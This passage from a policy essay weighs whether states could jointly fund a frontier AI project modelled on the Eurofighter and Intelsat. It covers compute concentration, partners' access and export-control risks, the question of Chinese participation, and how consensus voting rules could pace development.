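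Most governments have no AI laboratory comparable to the aircraft firms that the Eurofighter states brought to the programme. The United States accounted for 59 of the notable AI models released in 2025, China for 35 and South Korea for eight, according to a count reported by Brookings. Computing power is even more concentrated. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and China 231,000, according to Abecassis and colleagues. The other six members of the G7 had 79,000 combined, about one-fourteenth of the US total.

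If each partner insisted on its own laboratory, most would have to build one up first, as Spain did when it brought SENER into the engine company. The agency would then pay to train weaker firms while trying to keep up with stronger ones. States could instead contribute what they already have. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines that chip factories need, South Korea makes memory chips, and Britain and Canada have many researchers. This gives the smaller partners something to bargain with, but not people who know how to run the largest training runs.

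Abecassis and colleagues think the researchers might come. They found that 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who were born in Canada or France but built their careers in California, so it is weak evidence of how many would move. Forethought advises these countries against developing their own frontier models because catching up would be very hard.

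If the United States joined, the partnership would be lopsided. A partner could also lose access to the model for reasons unrelated to that partner, as with the German vetoes on Eurofighter exports. In June 2026 an American export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Brookings reports that the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that the American government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and had not seriously considered the effect on its allies. A treaty would need to guarantee the partners' access, and they might want a copy of the model on their own territory in case the guarantee failed.

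Whether to include China is a separate problem. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted the United States and China to champion their project together. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage and the technology's military uses. Forethought would invite China to join later, but not as a founder. An agency without China could still set standards for most of the leading laboratories, but its members could always cite Chinese competition when they wanted to move faster.

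### Consensus and the pace of development

Even if an AI agency's members made each decision within the Eurofighter's suggested limit of 40 working days, two decisions in a row could take almost four months. In about that time in 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to 30 per cent. If the members took seven years over a model, as the Eurofighter states did over the Tranche 2 upgrade, it would be useless long before they received it.

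Treaty organisations can move faster when they plan for disagreement. Intelsat's founders signed an interim agreement only two years after the United States committed to the project by law, and left the hardest questions for later. The United States started with about 60 per cent of the votes but needed another 12.5 per cent for important decisions. If the members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra share it needed fell to 8.5 per cent. The Europeans therefore could not block a decision forever, though the Americans still needed some allies. Brookings likewise recommends requiring a supermajority for the main decisions and leaving technical ones to professionals.

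Some people would welcome a slower customer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Their companies are already ahead, so a slower race might also protect their position. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that the whole industry did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported.

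A joint agency could help enforce such promises. Three competing laboratories may each want another two months of tests but fear that the others will use the time to overtake them. If all three worked under one contract and the agency refused to pay for the next stage until the tests were finished, none would fall behind by waiting. This would work only if the contract also covered the laboratories' own most advanced models, or if governments limited those by law. Otherwise, a laboratory could keep advancing its own models while work on the joint one was paused.

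An AI agency would have to choose carefully which decisions to slow down, because some delays, such as the Eurofighter partners' wait for a late budget, do not make a product safer. It could require broad agreement before a much larger training run or a wider release, but let its director stop a run or withdraw a model within hours. A state that wanted to restart the work would then have to persuade the others. If correcting a fault also required the consent of nine governments, a dangerous model could stay in use while they decided.
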